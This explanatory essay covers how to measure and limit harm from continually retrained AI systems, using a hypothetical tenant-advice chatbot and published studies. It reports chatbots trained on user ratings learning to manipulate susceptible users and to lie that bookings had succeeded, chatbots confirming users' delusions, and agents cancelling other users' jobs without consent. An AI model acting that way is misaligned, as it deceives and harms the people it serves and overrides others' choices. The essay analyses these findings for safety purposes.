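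A model can learn to exploit susceptible users without intending to. If 98 users give encouragement a thumbs-down and two give it a thumbs-up, the model gets the most reward by encouraging only those two. Ordinary tests can easily miss this. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. The firm behind the tenant chatbot could ask it 500 neutral questions about rent and still not learn how it answers a tenant who writes that she has nobody else to turn to.

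Williams and colleagues also tried two fixes. First, they mixed in conventional safety training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's test scores, so it could have given a developer false confidence. Second, they used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying that bookings had succeeded but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

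The users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers designed the susceptible ones to be exploitable. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does. Later evidence from real users supports part of the mechanism. Meta's experiment with hearts showed that approval from live users can reward an irritating habit, OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update after adding users' thumbs ratings to the reward used in training, and Anthropic has found that users rate some harmful conversations unusually highly. None of this work found a released product singling out susceptible users. To look for that, a developer would have to compare the answers its product gives to different kinds of people.

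### Signs of harm in ordinary use

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates what share of ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis. The table below lists these shares, and its last column applies them to 800 million weekly users, a number ChatGPT had passed by then.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
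|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, and OpenAI warned that small changes in its method could alter the estimates considerably. The figures don't show whether ChatGPT caused any of these crises. Many people are in crisis in any week, and some of them use ChatGPT, perhaps because they're in crisis. The figures do show how many people a bad update could reach when they are least able to question it.

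OpenAI also estimated that its latest model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's guidelines, but it did not report whether users fared better. The clinicians who graded responses agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts often disagree about what a good answer is.

Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The study looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that do not reflect their own values. The most common severe form was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In some of these, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives or intelligence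 services were stalking them. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 with this severe potential.

The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. A developer that tested Claude mainly on programming would have seen very little of the problem.

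The researchers also found that conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations in which a user had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average where users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, for instance by sending a partner a message that Claude had drafted and regretting it. Users who regretted what they did had a reason to complain, whereas someone whom a chatbot has persuaded of a conspiracy believes they have learned something important.

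An observational study like this can't establish that Claude caused the beliefs. Many users already had suspicions and asked Claude to confirm them, and they might have found confirmation elsewhere. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell what happened to users afterwards. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, the share with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the cause could be newer models, more trusting users or a change in which users give ratings.

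### Trials that last for weeks

Researchers assign chatbots at random to separate a chatbot's effects from the circumstances of the people who choose it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial at MIT with OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Each person got one of nine combinations of a format (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or free).

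In the best-known result, people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. But participants chose how long to spend, so this is only a correlation. Loneliness may lead people to use a chatbot for longer. On average, loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly, but every group had a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

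The comparison between formats is stronger but also has a flaw. When the researchers adjusted for time spent, people who used a voice chatbot were less lonely at the end than those who used text. But the format affected how long people used the chatbot, which averaged 4.35 minutes a day for text and 6.16 for the expressive voice. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can undo part of the benefit of random assignment, because the groups being compared are no longer alike in other ways.

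*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 2,028 British adults had a short conversation with a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to make it friendlier in some groups, with more jokes and simulated emotion, and colder in others. At first, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points. People with friendly versions nevertheless reported more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger wish for AI companionship in future.

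In Kirk and colleagues' trial, users' later ratings disagreed with their earlier ones, so a developer could give more weight to the twentieth rating than to the first and still respect users' judgement. This helps answer those who reject the distinction between approval and welfare on the grounds that adults can decide for themselves what is good for them and a developer has no business overruling their ratings. Giving later ratings more weight doesn't help people who never discover the harm, such as a tenant who settles with her landlord without learning that the chatbot misstated her rights.

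Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Users of the flattering version rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version. They spent no less time with other people, and their mood was no worse. The design supports a causal claim about flattery, but the effect is small and the researchers had planned this measure as exploratory. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. Letting users choose a chatbot's personality is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

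A chatbot's memory of its users seems to affect them less than repeated use does. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Some versions remembered earlier conversations or had a profile of the user, and others had neither. Several changes, including in how close people felt to the chatbot, came mainly with repeated use rather than personalisation. However, five days is short, and retraining a model on such conversations changes far more than its memory of one user.

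Not every trial finds harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later it had proved less habit-forming than the word games.

### Harm that averages hide

An average effect near zero can mean that the system affected no one, or that many people gained a little while a few lost a lot. Suppose a new version of the tenant chatbot raises the wellbeing of 98 tenants by 0.2 points each on a ten-point scale and lowers that of two others by 8 points each. The average rises by 0.036 points, so a firm that looked only at the average would release the new version.

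Kirk and colleagues found no average effect of the friendlier versions on emotional health. When they looked at how each person's ratings had changed, they found that 23% of participants had come to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they compare to the early stages of dependence. Friendly versions made this pattern more common, with about one additional case for every 23 people who had a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one. There was about one additional case for every 11 people who had a friendly chatbot and discussed emotional topics, compared with people who had a cold chatbot and discussed politics. The pattern is a statistical category, not a diagnosis, and these people may have recovered once the trial ended.

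Testing many subgroups can produce false findings. If a researcher tests 20 groups in which a chatbot has no effect, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming the tests are independent. Fang and colleagues found that people with a stronger tendency towards attachment became lonelier, but they had searched through many traits and presented the result as a hypothesis for others to test. It's better to name the groups in advance. Ibrahim and colleagues did so, and found no sign that flattery mainly affected people with few friends or high trust in AI. A firm running the tenant chatbot might therefore miss most of the people at risk if it protected only tenants it considered vulnerable.

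Some groups of users are too small for a trial of this kind to study. If OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% applied to the 981 people in the MIT trial, fewer than one would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week (981 × 0.0007 ≈ 0.7). The trial could therefore have found no serious harm even if ChatGPT were dangerous to everyone with those signs.

Long-term studies can detect effects that develop slowly, but they lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and surveyed them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, but only 439 people (37.1%) answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, which works only if their model of who drops out is right. People whose lives had become much worse, or who had happily stopped using the service, may have been less likely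 to reply. In a long-term study of a learning system, the firm would also need to record which checkpoints each tenant used, or it could not trace an injury to the version that caused it.

Complaints can reveal problems that trials are too small to catch. They can't show how common a harm is, because nobody knows how many injured people stay silent, and publicity can prompt many reports about an old fault. But if three tenants report the same wrong deadline, the firm can check it that night. The firm should accept complaints from relatives and caseworkers as well as users, since most of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still believed them. It could also ask a few hundred tenants for permission to phone them after their hearings. Their answers would cost more to collect than star ratings and arrive months later, but they would measure whether the advice had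 worked.

### Reading conversations to protect people

A developer has to examine what users write to find those in trouble. OpenAI does this during the conversation. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that the company had begun sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a model that follows safety guidelines more consistently, and that it planned to let users add trusted contacts.

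Such detection is unreliable because crises are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 0.07% of a million users show these signs, the detector catches 630 of those 700 people. It also flags 9,993 people without the signs (1% of 999,300), so only about 6% of the people it flags have them. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases.

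The harm from a false alarm depends on what the developer does next. A user whom OpenAI wrongly sends to a more careful model loses very little, but if the company wrongly contacted her family, it could reveal an illness, her sexuality or a plan to leave a violent partner. A developer should therefore demand much stronger evidence, and normally a human check, before it tells anybody else. The human check also reduces the user's privacy, because a stranger reads the conversation.

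People tell chatbots a great deal. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average, and friendlier versions of the chatbot raised that rating further. If users learn that someone may be reading their conversations, those with the most to hide may stop asking for help, possibly including the people the monitoring was meant to protect.

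Sharma and colleagues limited the intrusion by having models classify conversations and summarise groups of similar ones, so the researchers didn't read raw chats. This protected users, but nobody could follow one person from a first worried question to a delusion three weeks later. Doing so would require keeping a file on each user's state of mind. The firm behind the tenant chatbot can avoid much of this dilemma by monitoring for narrower hazards. It can check every answer that contains a court deadline without recording whether the tenant seems unstable. If it needs to keep sensitive conversations for safety checks, it should store them apart from its training data, restrict who can open them and delete them on a fixed date.

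### The states' claims against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and abused that trust. They say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves, and helped people plan violent attacks. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, also accused the company of lying about ChatGPT's safety.

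The eight states suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's impact on children are relying on consumer protection law, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits.

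OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and versions of its models suited to a user's age. In August it had introduced a set of features called ChatGPT for Teens. It said that "no system can be perfect" and that it would keep working with experts on further safeguards. It also wanted to work with states on rules for the whole AI industry rather than for one company, it said.

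The states still have to prove their allegations. Randomised experiments give them some support on one point, having found that people prefer flattering chatbots and that flattery can affect their judgement. The experiments don't show that OpenAI intended to exploit this, or that ChatGPT caused any particular injury or death. To prove those claims, the states would need the conversations themselves and internal records of what the company knew and when. If they win, the courts will have the difficult task of ordering safeguards that work on versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI has not yet trained.

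## How can a system harm people who never use it?

Ratings, complaints and trials can reveal harm to users, but they mostly leave out people without an account. An AI system can harm these people by producing output that depicts or targets them. It can also harm them through decisions that others base on its predictions, or through many small effects that add up, as when legal defences drafted by a chatbot lengthen a court's waiting list.

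### Sexualised images made with Grok

According to Newswav, users of the social network X gained a feature on 29 December 2025 for altering real photographs with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that users flooded Grok's X account with requests to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. Someone else had supplied the photographs, so the people in them were third parties.

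The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, separately estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, over nine days according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The same article reports a broader estimate by CCDH, which took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. With the help of AI, CCDH classified 12,995 of the sample (65%) as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million images, or 190 a minute according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. CCDH estimated that 23,000 of the images showed children.

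Chance could shift the total by only about 30,000 images either way, because the sample was so large. The figure for children is less precise. It corresponds to about 100 images in the sample, so the true number could plausibly be between 18,000 and 28,000. Mistakes by the classifying software could affect the figures more than chance. A count of images also does not show how many people appeared in them, or whether any had agreed.

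X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January, Newswav reports. Engadget reported that the standalone Grok app still undressed real people after that. Gilmour (2026) reported on 22 January, in *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*, that the UK Government had pressed X to "ensure full compliance with UK law". At 190 images a minute, each day of delay allowed about 270,000 more images.

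This harm came from a feature that launched on a single day, not from gradual drift. A tester could have found the hazard before launch by asking Grok to undress a volunteer in a photograph.

### Where could somebody have stopped the images?

The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay identifies several points where organisations can interrupt this kind of abuse. The table lists them, with the limits of each in a case like Grok's.

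| Point | Who can act | What they can do | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Compilers of datasets, with non-profit groups such as StopNCII | Remove images that match a database of known cases | A newly generated image matches nothing in the database |
| Generation | The model's developer | Stress-test the model and filter its output | The developer must want to do it |
| Publication | Social networks and websites | Remove an image when the victim reports it, as a US law of 2025 requires | Other people may already have seen or copied it |
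| Search and payment | Search engines and payment companies | Delist reported images and refuse to serve businesses that sell them | Many users share such images for nothing |
| Courts | The person in the image | Sue for disclosure under a US law of 2022 | She has to find out who was responsible |

The essay proposes that victims have the final say on which images come down, because detection software cannot find every fake. It also suggests that outsiders audit what image models produce. Dividing these checks among several organisations helps most when they are independent of one another. Musk's companies ran both the chatbot that made the images and the network that published them, so two of the five checks depended on the same owner.

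### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction can harm people who never see it. Suppose a bank's model estimates that a customer is likely to default on a loan, so the bank charges her more interest, and the higher payments make her more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use this example to introduce predictions that influence their own outcomes, which they call performative. The usual response is to keep retraining the model on the latest data:

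θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), for data Z drawn from D(θₜ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, ℓ(Z; θ) is its loss, or error, on an example Z, and D(θₜ) is the distribution of data that results when people act on the current model. The new model is therefore the best fit to data that the current model helped to shape. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces results in the same model.

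Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

s < γ / β

The sensitivity, s, is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the parameters. The strong convexity, γ, is the least the loss curves upwards, so a higher γ means the loss rises faster as the parameters move away from their best values. The smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the model's distance from the stable model by at most sβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if this factor is below 1.

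Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the bank's customers would default if the model predicted no risk. Each percentage point of predicted risk raises the actual default rate by half a point, because the bank charges riskier customers more interest, so s = 0.5. With squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 2, so the limit on s is 1. A model trained on old records predicts 10%, and 15% of customers default. The next model predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. The predictions settle at 20%, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. If each point of predicted risk added 1.2 points of defaults instead, the default rate would climb from 22% to 36% and then 54%, until nearly everybody defaulted.

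At 20%, the model's average prediction is exactly right, but twice as many customers default as would have without the model. Stability is therefore no evidence of safety. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish the stable model from the optimal one, which has the lowest prediction error after accounting for the model's own influence on outcomes. But even the optimal model minimizes only the bank's prediction error, not harm to borrowers.

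Repeated retraining may also never produce a stable model. If a navigation app predicts a jam on the main road, drivers avoid it and the road stays clear. The retrained app then predicts a clear road, and drivers return. Perdomo and colleagues describe a mathematical version of this case in which the model alternates between two answers forever.

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats the warning that the guarantee does not hold if any of the assumptions about convexity, smoothness or sensitivity fails. Large neural networks do not meet the convexity assumption, so the guarantee does not cover the nightly training of the tenant chatbot. The theorem still suggests measuring how much tenants' conversations and court papers change after a given change in the model.

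### Patrols that find crime where they look

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studied software that uses past crime records to decide where police should patrol. Officers can record only the crimes they come across, so where the software sends them affects its next batch of data.

In an invented example, a police force makes 1,000 patrols a month. A patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in district A and 11% in district B. The force splits its patrols equally in the first month, then divides each later month's patrols in proportion to the crimes recorded in each district the month before.

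| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 13 | 242 | 758 | 24 | 83 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |

The split in month 2 matches the true crime rates. After that, the software treats the extra patrols in B as evidence of extra crime, and the ratio between the districts grows by 10% every month. People in B who have never heard of the software face far more police stops than their neighbours in A, and the records appear to justify the difference. If the two districts had the same crime rate, this version would preserve whatever split the force began with, so a district that had been over-policed in the past would appear to have more crime.

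Ensign and colleagues proved that all patrols also eventually go to the district with the higher crime rate in a model with a longer memory, even if the rates are 10% and 11%. They then simulated pairs of districts in Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use. In one pair, assigning patrols in proportion to drug use would have sent 56.7% of officers to the first district, but the model eventually sent all of them there. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it.

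They propose discarding some of the records from heavily patrolled districts. The software keeps each record with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. In month 13, it would keep 24.2% of the records from B and 75.8% of those from A. That leaves, on average, about 20.2 records from B and 18.3 from A, which restores the correct ratio of 1.1.

In the simulations, the repaired system came close to the true rates. But Ensign and colleagues assumed that officers and residents record crime equally well everywhere, and they acknowledge that the repair might fail otherwise. Their work shows how such a loop can arise, but they did not measure how any actual police force behaved.

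### When cost stands in for illness

Data can also carry the effects of earlier decisions before a model is trained. American health systems use software to choose patients with complex illnesses for extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019) found that when one widely used program gave Black and white patients the same risk score, the Black patients were considerably sicker. The program predicted the cost of care, and because Black patients had less access to care, their care cost less than that of equally sick white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

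*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the predictions of cost were equally accurate for both groups. A test of accuracy would therefore have missed the problem, which came from the choice to predict cost, much as the tenant chatbot's problem came from its star ratings.

The program's manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth. It then worked with the researchers on a new target for the program to predict, which combined cost with the number of active chronic conditions. This cut one measure of the bias by 86%, or by 84% according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses that the original study covered one program at one medical centre, but the manufacturer's check makes it unlikely that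 the bias was limited to that centre.

More recently, the study on detecting racial biases tried a way to compare possible targets using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, so a developer could look for this kind of fault before training on the full dataset. However, *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, on payments in the US public insurance programme for older people, warns that doctors underdiagnose illness in some minority groups. A target that counts diagnosed conditions therefore also misses patients whose illness nobody has recorded.

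Obermeyer and colleagues did not study a retraining loop, but one could form. Patients the program passes over might receive less care, cost less the next year and so get even lower scores. Or their untreated illness might put them in hospital and raise their costs. Researchers would need follow-up data to tell which happens.

### Do different models give the same answers?

Some effects can't be seen in any single case. If a hundred charities used chatbots that all made the same mistake, their tenants would all make it at the same time. Using different suppliers would spread this risk only if the suppliers' models differed.

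In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar AI models' answers are. They asked each model 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculated how similar those lists were. A score near 1 means two answers are nearly the same. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

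In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same question must be somewhat similar because they share a subject. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity even when the two answers expressed different ideas. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that time was one of the least varied of twelve subjects, although 80.5% of the 750 answers they collected about it still mentioned a river.

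Neither study compared the models with people answering the same questions, so neither shows that AI makes writing more uniform. Most of the questions called for creative or exploratory answers, so they are only indirect evidence about legal letters. The court's several hundred similar defences could still come from more than one company's chatbot. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so a firm could try that before retraining its model. But variety helps only with questions that have several acceptable answers, not with questions such as when a court deadline falls.

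### Agents that compete for the same resource

People increasingly have AI agents act for them, and those agents interact with other people's agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when such agents share a scarce resource. In 77 scenarios, it compared a single coordinator serving every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the team's agents could message each other.

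| Shared resource | Measure of success | Coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code before a release | Value of code added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

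In a fourth setting, where agents placed group orders or bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's explicit request about twice as often as the teams did. The clinic is the clearest example of how such failures reach outsiders. Its calendar was full, so an agent could help an urgent patient only by moving the routine appointment of someone who had not asked any agent for anything.

The agents failed in different ways. In the computing task, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents did anything in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. Some GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order often had not yet read a message about the request.

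Paliskara and colleagues designed the scenarios to create conflict, so their results do not measure how often these failures occur in ordinary use. Separate agents can also do better than a coordinator. The Opus 5 teams in the clinic did so when they had stricter instructions on booking and following up information, succeeding 95.3% of the time. But when the agents belong to strangers, it is unlikely that anyone can give all of them those instructions.

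Correct information can also cause crowding. In a simulation by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, nine agents each had one job left and could choose between two servers. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two:

jobs completed = min(requests to A, 6) + min(requests to B, 2)

When the researchers told nine agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 that A had recovered from a failure and would stay available, all nine chose A every time. Only six jobs were completed and B went unused, whereas seven requests to A and two to B would have completed eight. With two other models, giving each agent a different number, without saying what it was for, spread out the requests and increased the number of jobs completed. A tenant chatbot could cause similar crowding by telling everyone about the same free legal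 clinic, even if all its answers were true.

### Estimating the effect on a court

Tests of a model cannot measure such systemic effects. The firm behind the tenant chatbot could introduce it in stages and compare places that have it with places that do not. Suppose the firm chooses six of twelve court districts at random and starts there in spring, leaving the other six until autumn. By autumn, average waiting times have risen from 8 weeks to 14 in the first six districts and from 8 to 11 in the others. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases:

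(14 − 8) − (11 − 8) = 3 weeks

Without the comparison districts, the firm would have attributed all six weeks to the chatbot, though three probably had another cause, such as rising rents. With only twelve districts, chance could still explain part of the difference.

The comparison has to be between courts, not tenants. In an ordinary A/B test, half the tenants in a town would get the chatbot, but all of them would wait in the same queue, so the test would find no difference in waiting times even if the chatbot had doubled them. Comparing courts is less reliable if tenants in the autumn districts use another company's chatbot, or if the firm's model changes so much over the summer that the two groups of districts receive different products.

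A simulation can give a warning before anyone is harmed. Suppose the court can hear 100 cases a week and normally receives 80. If chatbots add 10 cases a week, the court can still hear them all. If they add 25, the backlog grows by 5 cases a week. After 40 weeks it reaches 200, and each new case waits two extra weeks. A small pilot can therefore look harmless even when a full release would cause delays. Because real arrivals vary from week to week, delays would start sooner than this arithmetic suggests. The simulation's results depend on its assumptions, which the firm should check against the court's own figures.

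### Why is it hard to blame one developer?

Suppose the 25 extra cases come from three companies' chatbots, which add 10, 10 and 5. Each company can truthfully say that its chatbot alone would cause no delay, because the court has spare capacity for 20. Yet if any one company withdrew, the backlog would stop growing. Blame can be divided by number of cases only if somebody can tell which chatbot drafted each letter.

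Outside events complicate the matter further. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, extend the mathematics of retraining to data that change partly because of the model and partly for other reasons:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ

Pₜ is the part of the data that the model does not influence, and αₜ, between 0 and 1, is that part's share of the data at time t. If α is always 0.5, retraining can tolerate twice the sensitivity, because the model affects only half of the data it learns from. But the stable model may keep changing as rents or laws change. The formula separates the model's influence from these outside changes, but a developer who sees only the combined data needs a comparison group or other evidence to estimate α.

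### What can a developer be expected to foresee?

Developers can fairly object that nobody can forecast how a whole society will respond to a product. The results of *Worse Together* varied with the model and the setting, and researchers still disagree about how to measure the similarity of models' answers. It would be unreasonable to hold the maker of a tenant chatbot responsible for predicting how it will affect people's writing in ten years.

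The objection is much weaker when it is already known how the harm can happen. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay recounts that leading model developers promised the White House in 2024 to stress-test their models against producing sexual images of people without their consent, and that in 2025 Congress passed its law on removing such images. Anyone who released a tool for editing photographs of real people in December 2025 had ample warning, even if the scale of the harm was hard to predict. Similarly, since Ensign and colleagues and Obermeyer and colleagues published their work, developers who train systems on arrest or spending records have had good reason to check what those records leave out.

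Many cases lie between these extremes, because a developer can foresee the kind of harm but not its size. The tenant chatbot's makers could not have known that hearings would come four months late, but they knew that the chatbot drafts court papers and that a court can hear a limited number of cases. Regardless of who is responsible for studying the wider effects on society, only the firm can count the defences its chatbot drafts each week, and it can ask the court how many more it can handle.

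## How can harm be limited while the system keeps changing?

The firm behind the tenant chatbot can ask a court how many defences it can handle, but it then has to keep every future checkpoint within that number. It can make harm rarer, expose fewer people to each new version, or end the harm sooner. For any one hazard, these limits combine in a rough estimate:

harmful cases = conversations per day × harm rate × days until the firm detects and reverses the fault

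Halving any factor halves the total harm, so a firm that cannot test enough can partly make up for it with a smaller release or a faster rollback. *Extensible, Adaptive and Dynamic RAI Risk Assessment* ("RAI" means responsible AI), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lists similar options: reduce how often harm occurs, limit its consequences, and respond to them better. CSIRO considers a "done-once-and-forget" assessment inadequate for AI that keeps learning.

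### What a clean test result proves

Suppose the firm tests one checkpoint in 10,000 conversations and finds no harm. The true rate may still be above zero. If each conversation has a probability *p* of causing harm, the chance that *n* independent conversations all turn out well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

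The 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded up, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 10,000 tests with no harmful result, the firm can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below 3 in 10,000. Over 10 million conversations, that still allows up to 3,000 harmful cases.

The tests must be independent of one another and resemble real use. Ten thousand rewordings of one question about late repairs are closer to one test than to ten thousand, and the firm's staff may not think to write like a frightened tenant who mentions her eviction notice only in the fourth message. Testers must also recognise harm. If they miss half of it, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

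To show that one version's harm rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 clean tests, and the result covers only that version. Cursor can release a checkpoint every five hours, or 1,752 a year. If all of those versions were just over the limit, about 88 would still pass, because each would have a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure. To keep the chance of passing even one unsafe version at 5% for the whole year, the developer can divide the 5% equally among the versions:

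clean tests per version ≈ 10,000 × ln(number of versions / 0.05)

| Updates | Versions a year | Clean tests per version | Clean tests a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Weekly | 52 | 69,000 | 3.6 million |
| Nightly | 365 | 89,000 | 32 million |
| Every five hours | 1,752 | 105,000 | 183 million |

Software might grade 105,000 coding tests in five hours, but a housing lawyer who needed two minutes per answer would take almost 3,000 hours to check the 89,000 answers from one night.

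Requiring zero failures also means rejecting good versions. A version that harms one user in 100,000 is ten times better than the limit requires, but has only about a 35% chance of getting through 105,000 tests without a failure. The firm can allow a few failures if it runs more tests. For a single version, allowing two failures raises the number of tests needed from 30,000 to about 63,000.

These figures don't account for how closely each checkpoint resembles the one before. Earlier results are therefore some evidence about the current checkpoint, but there is no general rule for how much weight the firm should give them. In a study by Shao and colleagues, a simulated customer-service agent behaved stably for dozens of rounds, then suddenly became much less safe.

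The firm could reduce testing by keeping the facts that would do the most harm if wrong out of the part that learns. For example, its conventional deadline calculator could supply every date. Nightly training could then change how the chatbot explains a deadline but not how the calculator works it out. The firm would mainly have to test whether the chatbot gives the calculator the right notice date and copies the answer correctly. Updating weekly instead of nightly would also cut the year's tests by about 86%.

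### Smaller releases and faster reversals

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, and a faulty new version harms one user in every 10,000 conversations. If everyone gets the new version and the developer takes three days to detect and reverse the fault, the estimate is 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 3 = 300 harmful cases. If only 1% of conversations use the new version, the estimate falls to three.

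The developer would probably need more than three days with a small release, though, because evidence of the fault would accumulate a hundred times more slowly. Suppose staff notice the fault once 50 harmful cases have come to light, and then need a day to reverse it.

| When a harm comes to light | Share of conversations | Days to notice | Days to reverse | Harmful cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 100% | 0.5 | 1 | 150 |
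| Immediately | 1% | 50 | 1 | 51 |
| After three weeks | 100% | 21.5 | 1 | 2,250 |
| After three weeks | 1% | 71 | 1 | 72 |

When harm is visible immediately, a fault harms 50 people before anyone notices, whatever the size of the release. A small release then protects only the people whom the fault would have harmed on the last day before it was stopped. It helps far more when harm comes to light late, as with legal advice that a court will not test for weeks.

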